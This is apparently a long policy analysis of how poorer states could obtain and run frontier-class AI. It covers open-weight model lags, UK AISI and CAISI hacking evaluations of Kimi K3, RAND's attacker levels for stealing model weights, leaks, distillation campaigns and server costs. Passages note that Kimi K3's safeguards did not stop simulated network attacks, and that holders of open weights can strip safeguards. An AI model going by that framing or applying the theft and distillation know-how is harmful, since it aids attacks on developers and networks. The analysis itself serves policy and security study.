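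The open-weight models were cheaper at list prices. A full attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Cheap attempts help with tasks that a model sometimes solves, because the user can try again, but they don't help with steps that it never gets past.

### The tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the two government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, but far behind the best closed models.

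Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. A model must write working exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It earns credit for each stage it reaches. It first has to trigger the flawed code and reproduce a crash, then read and write memory at will, then take control of the order in which the program runs its instructions. The last and most severe stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target.

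K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to the chart that The Decoder reproduced. The gap is wider at the last stage, which K3 reached on none of the 41 tasks and the most cyber-capable models reached on an average of 20. The practical gap is larger than the difference in scores, because an attacker who wants control of a machine gains little from an exploit that stops halfway.

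On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without help once someone has given it a way in, which only a few closed models could do before. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because nobody defends it, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and its designers built in a route for the attacker. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

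The institutes attach two caveats to the comparison. First, they switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the most these models could do, but the versions on public sale have those safeguards on. K3 is therefore being compared with what the American developers hold, which can do more than what their ordinary customers can use. Second, K3's hosting arrangement limited which tests the institutes could run, so they estimated its overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone. The other models' scores rest on more tasks in more areas, so K3's score has a wider margin of error. However, the simulated network, which is a separate test, supports the same conclusion.

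Moonshot appears to have published K3's weights as planned. Forkast (2026), a trade publication, reported shortly before the release that the full model would come out under a "Modified-MIT" licence, and later gave 27 July as the release date. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice, but a modified version can add conditions. @IT reports that RedMonk found Moonshot's terms stricter for K3 than for Kimi K2. None of this comes from Moonshot itself, and the exact terms are less certain than the release.

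### Do benchmarks flatter open-weight models?

Developers can prepare their models for public tests. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may be too low for this reason, since open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. K3 fits this pattern, as RedMonk finds it level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index but only tenth on the Vals Index, which has more practical tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a lag of about seven months on a test that few developers are likely to have prepared for, reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

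Testers have also disagreed about GLM-5.2. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on par with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but CAISI judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. The tests covered different work, which may explain part of the disagreement. A model can also match the leaders on a test that all strong models pass and still trail them on a harder one.

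UK AISI, however, found a lag of only 4 to 7 months even on its own tasks, which are presumably harder to practise for than a public benchmark. It believes its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

Open-weight models have also done well at real work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an experiment with Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than discovering a new flaw, because a published fix shows an attacker where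 the flaw is.

GLM-5.3 also shows how fast an open-weight developer can improve. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced the model about two months after GLM-5.2 and said that both use the same base model and that all the gains came from additional training.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but only by months. The longest measured estimate of the lag for the leading models is seven months, and adding three months to correct for this still gives less than a year.

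### When developers hold back their strongest models

Leading laboratories don't always release their best models, and Epoch AI's calculation can't include a model without public test results. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after sales begin. The published lag would be four months, but the open-weight model would have arrived seven months after the developer began using its own. A state whose opponent gets early access to such models faces the longer lag.

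Large jumps at the frontier make past lags a poor guide to future ones. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest increases in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected open-source models and Chinese developers to match Mythos's cyber abilities within six to twelve months, which would be between October 2026 and April 2027. K3 clearly hadn't matched them by July. Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3, a model from August, trails by six or seven months puts it level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos, which also suggests that the early end of Amodei's forecast was too early.

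Restrictions on closed models can also shrink the gap for ordinary customers. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, came under attack in July 2026, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used a GLM model for its defence, although the closed models were stronger on paper, as @IT recounts. A government that rents a model for security work could run into the same problem, while one that holds open weights can remove the safeguards. On cyber tasks, open-weight models are therefore further behind the unrestricted models that developers keep for themselves and selected partners than behind the versions on general sale.

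The gap may also widen because catching up is getting harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months. The United States had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese firms, and American developers had made distillation harder. Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, although Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores.

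The nine-month figure is a projection, and Raschka's figure of 93 days for the same Kimi model came out only days later. An 18-point gap is compatible with a three-month lag, because the lag is measured from the day a closed model first reached the Kimi model's score. If the leading closed model has just jumped ahead, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag grows only later, if the next open-weight models fail to match the jump.

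Most estimates of the lag also leave out some of the delay before a state can use a model. RedMonk finds that developers are taking longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, and that the reasons are shifting from safety checks to business. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model but took 96 days for Llama 3.1. Moonshot took 11 days for K3. Any time a state spends waiting for chips and staff adds to the delay.

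## Getting weights by theft, leak or copying a model's answers

A free model that trails the best closed ones by a few months is good enough for most government work. A government that wants a model as good as the best closed ones, or one its developer has never put on general sale, may have to get it without permission. It can steal the weights, obtain a leaked copy, or train its own model on the closed model's answers.

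### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies, for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5, and matches each to a security level, SL1 to SL5, the protection a developer would need against such attacks. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same definitions.

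| Attack level | People and time | Budget per operation | RAND's examples | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
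| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading states |
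| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly stop most of these |

The levels describe operations, not countries, so one agency may run an OC2 attack on one target and an OC4 attack on another. The budgets exclude what the attacker already has. An OC3 group starts with major hacking infrastructure, and an OC4 operation can also draw on support only a state can provide, such as legal cover. A ministry with $10 million but no hackers therefore could not mount an OC4 operation.

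RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights in nine categories, which include software break-ins, stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, physical access and recruited insiders. The experts judged that only eight of the 38 were out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Theft is harder than this suggests, because the scores rate single steps against an average technology company with basic defences, and a real theft usually takes several steps.

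Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have many of the protections at the two lowest security levels, and that an ordinary company can achieve SL3. Reaching SL4 or SL5 would change how the company works and might need government help. Their judgement concerns research secrets, but if it roughly holds for weights too, a competent state intelligence service would face defences designed, at best, to stop criminals.

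### Which states could do it

Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea could probably reach OC2 with their own people. Any of them could find the $1 million for an OC3 operation, but they could not find the ten experienced hackers with working infrastructure that it requires. They could try to hire a private hacking firm or bribe one of the developer's employees, but both would be risky for a government with little experience of espionage.

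The Gulf monarchies can buy the capability for OC3 operations and probably for some OC4 operations. Reuters reported in 2019 that the United Arab Emirates had hired former American intelligence operatives for a hacking unit. But the Emirates depend on American chips, so they have a lot to lose if the United States catches them stealing from an American laboratory.

Iran has run capable state hacking groups for over a decade and probably falls between OC3 and OC4. North Korea very likely reaches OC4. RAND cites an allegation that Pyongyang spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget, or $400 million to $800 million a year, on cyber operations. If all of that went to OC4 operations at $10 million each, it would pay for 40 to 80 a year. A single OC5 operation at the top of RAND's range, $1 billion, would take 15 to 30 months of the entire cyber budget, and there is no public sign that North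 Korea has the skills for one.

North Korea is an exception among poor states because its hackers bring in enough money to fund their own growth. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and US investigators blamed it for the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. North Korean IT workers have also used false identities to get remote jobs at Western companies. RAND places insiders at OC3 because they start with access that outsiders have to gain.

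These skills carry over only partly to stealing weights. A thief can transfer cryptocurrency in seconds, but a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and RAND expects this size to make copying easier to notice or prevent. But North Korea can keep trying. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), twenty independent attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.64). That chance would be lower if the target learned from each failure.

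### Two leaks

RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its references are to Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Both leaks apparently began with a copy the developer had shared, so nobody had to break into its systems.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over file-sharing networks. Anyone could then use the model, and a good home computer could run the smallest of its four versions. Meta's licence allowed only research use, but in practice only law-abiding companies were held back by it.

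In Meta's own tests, the largest version of LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, performed about as well as PaLM, which Google had described eleven months before the leak. LLaMA was therefore a borderline case of "frontier-class" when it leaked, and it fell further behind within two weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-4. It was also a raw text predictor that users had to fine-tune before it would follow instructions reliably.

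The Mistral model appeared in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The copy was quantized (its weights were stored with fewer bits to save memory) and carried a watermark that could help Mistral recognise it. Anyone with one or two powerful graphics cards could run it. Users' informal tests, which are weak evidence, put Miqu close to GPT-4 on some tasks. GPT-4 was then ten months old, so Miqu may have counted as frontier-class.

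Neither leak gave its users an advantage for long. Meta published Llama 2 openly in July 2023, four months after the LLaMA leak, and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 in April 2024, less than three months after the Miqu leak.

### No confirmed theft by a state

As of December 2026, no state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo on foreign copying of American AI. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the memo accuses foreign entities of using proxy accounts to query the models at scale, which is distillation and does not involve taking the weights. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) gives a different impression, describing foreign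 entities breaking into American networks to extract models.

A successful theft could easily stay secret, because the original file stays in place and outsiders would have little to notice if a state ran its copy offline. RAND reports that the most advanced intruders usually go undetected for years. Many national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. In April 2023 OpenAI told its staff that a hacker had got into an internal discussion forum, but the public learned of it only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems that held the models.

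The lack of publicly known thefts is consistent with none or a handful, but it still makes widespread theft unlikely. Suppose that one theft in five becomes public within two years, again an invented figure. If three thefts had happened by late 2024, the chance of hearing of none by now would be about even (0.8<sup>3</sup> = 0.51). With ten thefts, it would be only 11 per cent.

Using a restricted model without permission is different from stealing its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They could use a model only while the key worked, and they never had a copy of it. A state that did the same would also get only temporary access, at someone else's expense.

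### What a stolen copy lacks

RAND thinks that to use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which determines how the weights fit together. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated that the computing cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). That estimate probably assumes a busy service, so a government with a few dozen users would pay much more per token.

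A stolen model also takes more work to run than a published one. When a developer publishes a model, it usually explains the design, and outside programmers adapt the serving software that spreads the model across many chips and queues users' requests. A thief has to do this work alone. Stolen weights also lack the search tools, coding tools and other programs that come with a commercial model. North Korea or Iran could probably build replacements in some months with a good team, but Nepal would struggle.

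The thief also does not get later versions. A copy of the best model, stolen on the day of its release, stays frontier-class for about a year, compared with eight months for a free model that trails the best by four months. To keep this advantage, the thief would have to steal a new model every year from a company that may have discovered the previous theft.

### Why steal when a free model trails by months?

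The earlier example based on Commey's model gives a rough idea of how much time theft could save a state seeking a withheld AI model. With theft as an option, the state waited 1.25 years on average. Without it, the state would wait 1.4 years, about two months longer. If developers stopped publishing weights, the state would wait 3.3 years with the option of theft and 5 years without it, a difference of 20 months. On these invented numbers, stricter controls on publishing would make theft much more attractive.

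For now, a hacking unit gains more from stealing cryptocurrency than from stealing model weights. North Korea can spend the proceeds on anything, including smuggled chips, but stolen weights are of little use to it until it has the hardware to run them.

Some states might steal anyway, most obviously to get a model that its developer hasn't released. The best closed models were far better than Kimi K3 at writing exploits that take full control of a target, and an attacker may need that level of skill. A state might also want to study the model its enemy uses for defence and rehearse attacks against it. Spies already inside a developer's network for another reason may copy the weights because they can. A thief that can't run a model might trade it to a richer partner for chips or weapons. All these motives fit North Korea and Iran far better than Ghana or Nepal.

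### Stealing know-how

A spy might also steal the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. In March 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while secretly working with Chinese firms.

Insights are harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few secure servers, but its researchers remember insights and can share some of them in a short conversation. The twenty experts in the study worried most about human sources, including employees who talk too freely at conferences and social events. They judged several routes feasible even for an OC1 attacker, because those routes depend more on the victim's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

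Most of this knowledge would do little for a less-resourced state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold saving each year. A thief who got a year's worth of insights could therefore train the same model for about a third of the computing cost. This would save a large sum for a company that trains frontier models, but a government that trains none would save nothing.

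The exception is knowledge about improving a model after its main training. Methods for fine-tuning a model, prompting it and connecting it to tools are relatively cheap to apply, and the study warns that they could help small teams get much more out of public models. A thirty-person hacking unit, for example, could use such a method immediately.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, without needing the teacher's weights or training recipe. Just Security describes it as an established and often legitimate technique. Developers regularly use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models.

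The developer of the student sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and fine-tunes the student on these pairs. For a question *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss *L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>), where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. A lower loss means the student is more likely to answer as the teacher did. Answers that show the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

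Copying a model's answers can be very cheap on a small scale. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to make Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. Alpaca followed instructions much better than plain LLaMA, but it was still a small model and made many factual mistakes.

### The accusations of 2026

Chinese developers have allegedly done the same on a far larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Fortune, 2026). According to Lawfare, Anthropic later told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

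On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the firms had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Two days later Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. This period overlaps with the period covered in Anthropic's letter to lawmakers, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

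Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, and the company benefits if the US government acts against its Chinese competitors. The agencies' advisory makes the accusation more credible, although the government isn't neutral either. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the firms' models improved from what they collected.

According to the Washington Examiner, Kratsios acknowledges in his memo that distilled models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese firms had collected. Both can be true if a distilled model comes close to the original on the kinds of task it was trained on but stays weaker on others. Anthropic also says that the original's safeguards don't carry over, and that distillation can improve a model's performance on dangerous biological or cyber tasks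 even when the copied answers contain little about them.

### Who gains from distillation

A less-resourced state could afford to buy the answers. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had produced 2,000 tokens, a customer paying an assumed $25 per million tokens would have spent about $7.5 million. Such a state is much more likely to lack a strong student model of its own, the chips to train it and engineers who can tell good training examples from bad.

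DeepSeek's spending shows that a developer needs much more than another model's answers. The firm reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. The US agencies object that this figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation, but it also leaves out much larger costs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

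A poor state could instead use a free model as the student, as the Stanford team did. This makes sense for a narrow job, such as summarising court records in Nepali, but it is a bad way to get a better general model. The Chinese developers have already trained their free models on answers from American models, with more chips and experience than a poor state has.

American developers are also making distillation harder. The agencies advise them to vary their models' answers, limit the reasoning they show and secretly send suspected copiers to weaker models. A government with few specialists might not notice that it was training on deliberately poor answers. But Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security firm Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which might make distillation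 cheaper.

States that can't distill a frontier model themselves still benefit when someone else does and publishes the weights. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to US agencies, Moonshot took "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, and DeepSeek used several American models to train R1. Both firms then published their models' weights. If the agencies are right, a ministry in Accra that downloads K3 gets some of Fable's abilities without dealing with Anthropic.

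The ministry would be wise to run the downloaded model on its own machines. Anthropic says that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude to collect training data, and that some of the material came from "state-affiliated actors". A government that uses one of these firms' online services may therefore be sending its questions to both a Chinese company and an American one.

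This indirect route also makes poor states dependent on the outcome of a dispute in which they have no say. If American developers block distillation, and if distillation has contributed as much to free models as Anthropic believes, the free models of 2027 will fall further behind the closed ones. Ghana and Nepal would then get weaker models, even though they were not the target of the measures.

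## The hardware and staff needed to run a frontier-class model

Downloading Kimi K3 gives a ministry in Accra a very large file. To get answers from the model, the ministry has to load the whole file into the memory of fast chips and employ people who can keep those chips working.

### How much memory the weights take up

The number of weights and the precision of each one determine the size of the file:

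bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. An H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1.128 terabytes. K3 therefore needs three servers at 8 bits or two at 4 bits just to hold its parameters, and answering queries takes additional memory.

The lower figure is the relevant one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement of the model, reports that the company publishes the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4 and used that precision in training from the first round of fine-tuning onwards. The 4-bit file is therefore the original, so a government that uses it loses no quality. The file is slightly larger than the rule predicts because small blocks of weights share an extra scaling number and there are other parts to store. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3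 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide to running the model on rented chips, gives its measured size as 1,561 gigabytes.

Twelve H200s could hold that much, but in practice K3 needs sixteen. The usual way to spread a model across chips is to give each chip an equal slice of every layer, so the number of chips must divide evenly into both the 96 attention heads (units that relate words to each other) in each of K3's layers and the layers' width of 7,168. Hyperstack calculates that only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 do. Sixteen H200s leave about 700 gigabytes for working memory, which stores the context of each conversation.

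vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of instructions from the project behind a popular free program for serving models, recommends the same two H200 servers with a fast network between them. With newer chips one server is enough, though only just. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says the model "can barely fit" on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300s. Moonshot's own recommendation is much higher, at 64 or more chips. The difference is mostly about the number of users. Sixteen chips can run K3 for an office, while a company that sells K3 to the public needs larger groups of chips to serve many customers cheaply.

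### Memory and speed are separate limits

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its weights divided among 896 separate blocks called experts. For each token, a small part of the model called a router chooses the 16 experts that seem most useful, and the rest are not used. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical summary published with the weights, reports that 104 billion weights are active for any one token, or under 4 per cent of the total. DeepSeek's R1 worked the same way on a smaller scale, with 37 billion of its 671 billion weights active (*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026).

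The router may choose any expert for the next token, so all 896 experts, and therefore the full 2.8 trillion weights, have to stay in memory. Speed depends mainly on the 104 billion weights used for each token. The chips have to read at least 52 gigabytes of weights to produce one token (104 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte), so memory that delivers *B* gigabytes a second gives a single user at most *B* ÷ 52 tokens a second. Real systems are slower because the chips also have to exchange results. On sixteen Nvidia GB300s, the vLLM project measured 118 tokens a second for one user, and 370 when a small helper model predicted the next few tokens for K3 to check.

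This split gives a poor state the option of running K3 on a large server with no AI chips, which it wouldn't have with an ordinary model of the same size. Such a server can have two terabytes of ordinary memory, which is enough to hold K3. If that memory delivers 500 gigabytes a second, a plausible figure for such a machine, K3 would produce fewer than ten tokens a second. K3 also reasons at length before it answers, and users can't switch this off. When Hyperstack asked it to introduce itself in one sentence, 109 of the 135 tokens it produced were reasoning. An answer that takes 5,000 tokens would need almost nine minutes at best. That might be fast enough for sorting captured documents overnight, provided someone can get the software to work, but it is far too slow for an agent (a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools) that has to take hundreds of steps.

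On older AI chips, memory is the first limit. Hyperstack got K3 working on 32 H100s, earlier Nvidia chips that have 80 gigabytes of memory each and are not among those vLLM recommends. The company says the model kept its full context window of about a million tokens, but its log shows working memory for only 140,352 tokens and a limit of 49 requests at once. Split among 49 requests, that is under 2,900 tokens each, or roughly four pages of text. The installation could answer short questions for a busy office or read a few long reports, but not both at the same time.

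### Smaller models that fit on one server

A government can avoid the second server by choosing a smaller model. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights and fits on one server of eight H200s at 8 bits. Scores published by Moonshot AI suggest that it is nearly as good as K3 at answering questions but much worse at finishing long jobs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, K3 scores 93.5 and GLM-5.2 scores 91.2. On SWE-Marathon, which consists of long software projects, the scores are 42 and 13. On AutomationBench, which tests the automation of work across several programs, they are 30.8 and 12.9. Moonshot chose these tests and ran many of them itself, so the gaps may overstate K3's lead, but they match what UK AISI found with hacking tasks.

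Newer small models have closed some of this gap. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) presents a model with 375 billion weights, 23 billion of them active. At 8 bits it would take up 375 gigabytes, a third of the memory of one H200 server, and at 4 bits it would fit on two H200s. Its developers report that it came second to GLM-5.2 on five tests of agent work and first among open-weight models on another, where it also beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It did less well at browsing the web. The three closed models in the comparison were not their developers' strongest, so the results don't show that K2-Horizon matches the frontier. They do suggest that a government willing to wait a few months can get much of an older model's ability with half the hardware.

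A single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 48 billion weights at 4 bits each, and fewer in practice because running the model also takes memory. A model of that size can translate, summarise and search documents. It would probably do even worse than GLM-5.2 on long tasks, and few such models would count as frontier-class.

### What a small installation costs

AI server prices vary by buyer and month, and sellers seldom publish them. The estimate below uses round, assumed figures for two H200 servers in a country with fairly low salaries. It spreads the equipment cost over four years, Lamichhane's longer estimate of chips' useful life.

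| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers with eight H200s each | $350,000 per server | $175,000 |
| Network, storage, backup power and cooling equipment | $300,000 | $75,000 |
| Electricity | 20 kilowatts for the servers and 8 for cooling, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $37,000 |
| Staff | Six engineers at $50,000 each | $300,000 |
| **Total** | | **$587,000** |

Hyperstack rented 32 H100s for $80 an hour, or about $700,000 for a full year excluding the cost of engineers, an amount almost any government could afford. It also offers them for $64 an hour if the customer accepts that the company can take the machines back whenever it needs them.

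Public projects often cost more than their parts. Each chip in the table costs $62,500, including its share of the surrounding equipment. CNAS lists a French project, Adastra2, with 112 AMD chips and a budget of $26.45 million, or about $236,000 per chip, although the budget may cover more than the machine. The installation in the table also has no spare server. If one of the two servers fails, K3 stops until someone repairs the server, and a replacement part could take weeks to reach Kathmandu or Port Moresby. A second site would double the equipment bill. Woodward and Rogoyski's far higher estimate for domestic infrastructure covers a service that the whole government and critical industries can rely on.

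Staff account for half of the total. Keeping one engineer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. The sixth handles security. An office that uses the model only on weekdays could manage with two or three engineers if it accepts that a fault on Friday night won't be dealt with until Monday.

K3 is easy to start but harder to keep running correctly. Hyperstack's servers downloaded the model file in about 32 minutes and answered their first question eleven minutes after the software started. But *Kimi K3*, the October version of vLLM's instructions, lists pages of settings that depend on the exact chip, driver and network. On AMD's chips, one wrong combination can corrupt the model's answers without an error message. K3 also sometimes formats its requests to other programs in a way the serving software doesn't expect. Hyperstack's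 set-up lets anyone who can reach the server use the model without a password, so the company tells readers to block all outside addresses.

An experienced engineer would deal with these problems in hours. A ministry without one might not notice the corrupted answers, and an intelligence service could base decisions on them. Because the job requires this experience, the six salaries are the least certain line in the table. An engineer who can do it could earn several times $50,000 working remotely for a foreign company.

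### From one office to thousands of agents

Suppose an office of 200 people asks 20 questions each per day, and the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,500 for each question. Moonshot's online service charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so the office would pay $114 a day, or about $28,500 for 250 working days. Its own servers would cost twenty times as much and stand idle most of the time. For ordinary office work, a government should run its own copy only if it has a strong reason to keep the questions secret or to protect itself against being cut off from the service.

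The cost estimate is different for agents because they run around the clock and process far more text than they generate. At each step, an agent sends the model the full record of its work so far. An agent might make 1,000 requests a day, each with 100,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for text that its servers have recently processed, and reports that this covers over 90 per cent of what coding agents send. At 90 per cent, each request costs 7.2 cents, made up of 2.7 for the repeated text, 3 for the new text and 1.5 for the answer. The agent therefore costs $72 a day, or about $26,000 a year.

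The cost estimate for running these agents on a government's own chips starts from vLLM's tested settings, which cover up to 56 agent sessions at once on 16 GB200s. It assumes that 56 is the limit, that each group of 16 costs $1.5 million with its equipment and draws 40 kilowatts with cooling, and that the staff grows from 6 to 15 and then to 40.

| Use | Moonshot's online service, per year | Own chips | Own installation, per year | Power |
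|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of 200 people | $28,500 | 16 H200s | $0.6 million | 28 kilowatts |
| 56 agents | $1.5 million | 16 GB200s | $0.7 million | 40 kilowatts |
| 1,000 agents | $26 million | 288 GB200s | $8.5 million | 720 kilowatts |
| 5,000 agents | $131 million | 1,440 GB200s | $40 million | 3.6 megawatts |

With this much use, owning the chips is much cheaper than renting the model, but the government has to pay up front. Running 5,000 agents would take $135 million of equipment, and nearly as many chips as the South Korean consortium used to train a whole model. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. Each group of chips might serve more than 56 agents, because agents spend part of their time waiting for other programs. However, a state that has to buy chips through intermediaries would pay more for them.

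The table also shows that a lack of resources starts to matter when a state wants to run a model at scale. Ghana could give an office of analysts a frontier-class assistant, and so could North Korea if it had sixteen suitable chips. Neither could easily run thousands of agents that continuously search foreign networks for flaws. If the side that can make the most attempts wins a contest between hackers and defenders, as Woodward and Rogoyski's argument about the volume of attacks suggests, a poor state would still be at a disadvantage against a rich one with the same weights.

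### How a government gets the chips

Most governments buy Nvidia chips or rent them from someone who has bought them. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any such project outside China that uses no American technology. For a state under no sanctions, sixteen chips are a small order, and the main problem is competing with customers who want thousands.

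Renting chips in a foreign data centre is faster than building one and needs fewer local staff. The renting state controls the model, but the data centre's owner or the owner's government can switch the machines off and might be able to inspect what runs on them. A sanctioned state would have to rent through a front company. This is realistic for North Korea, whose workers already use false identities to get jobs abroad.

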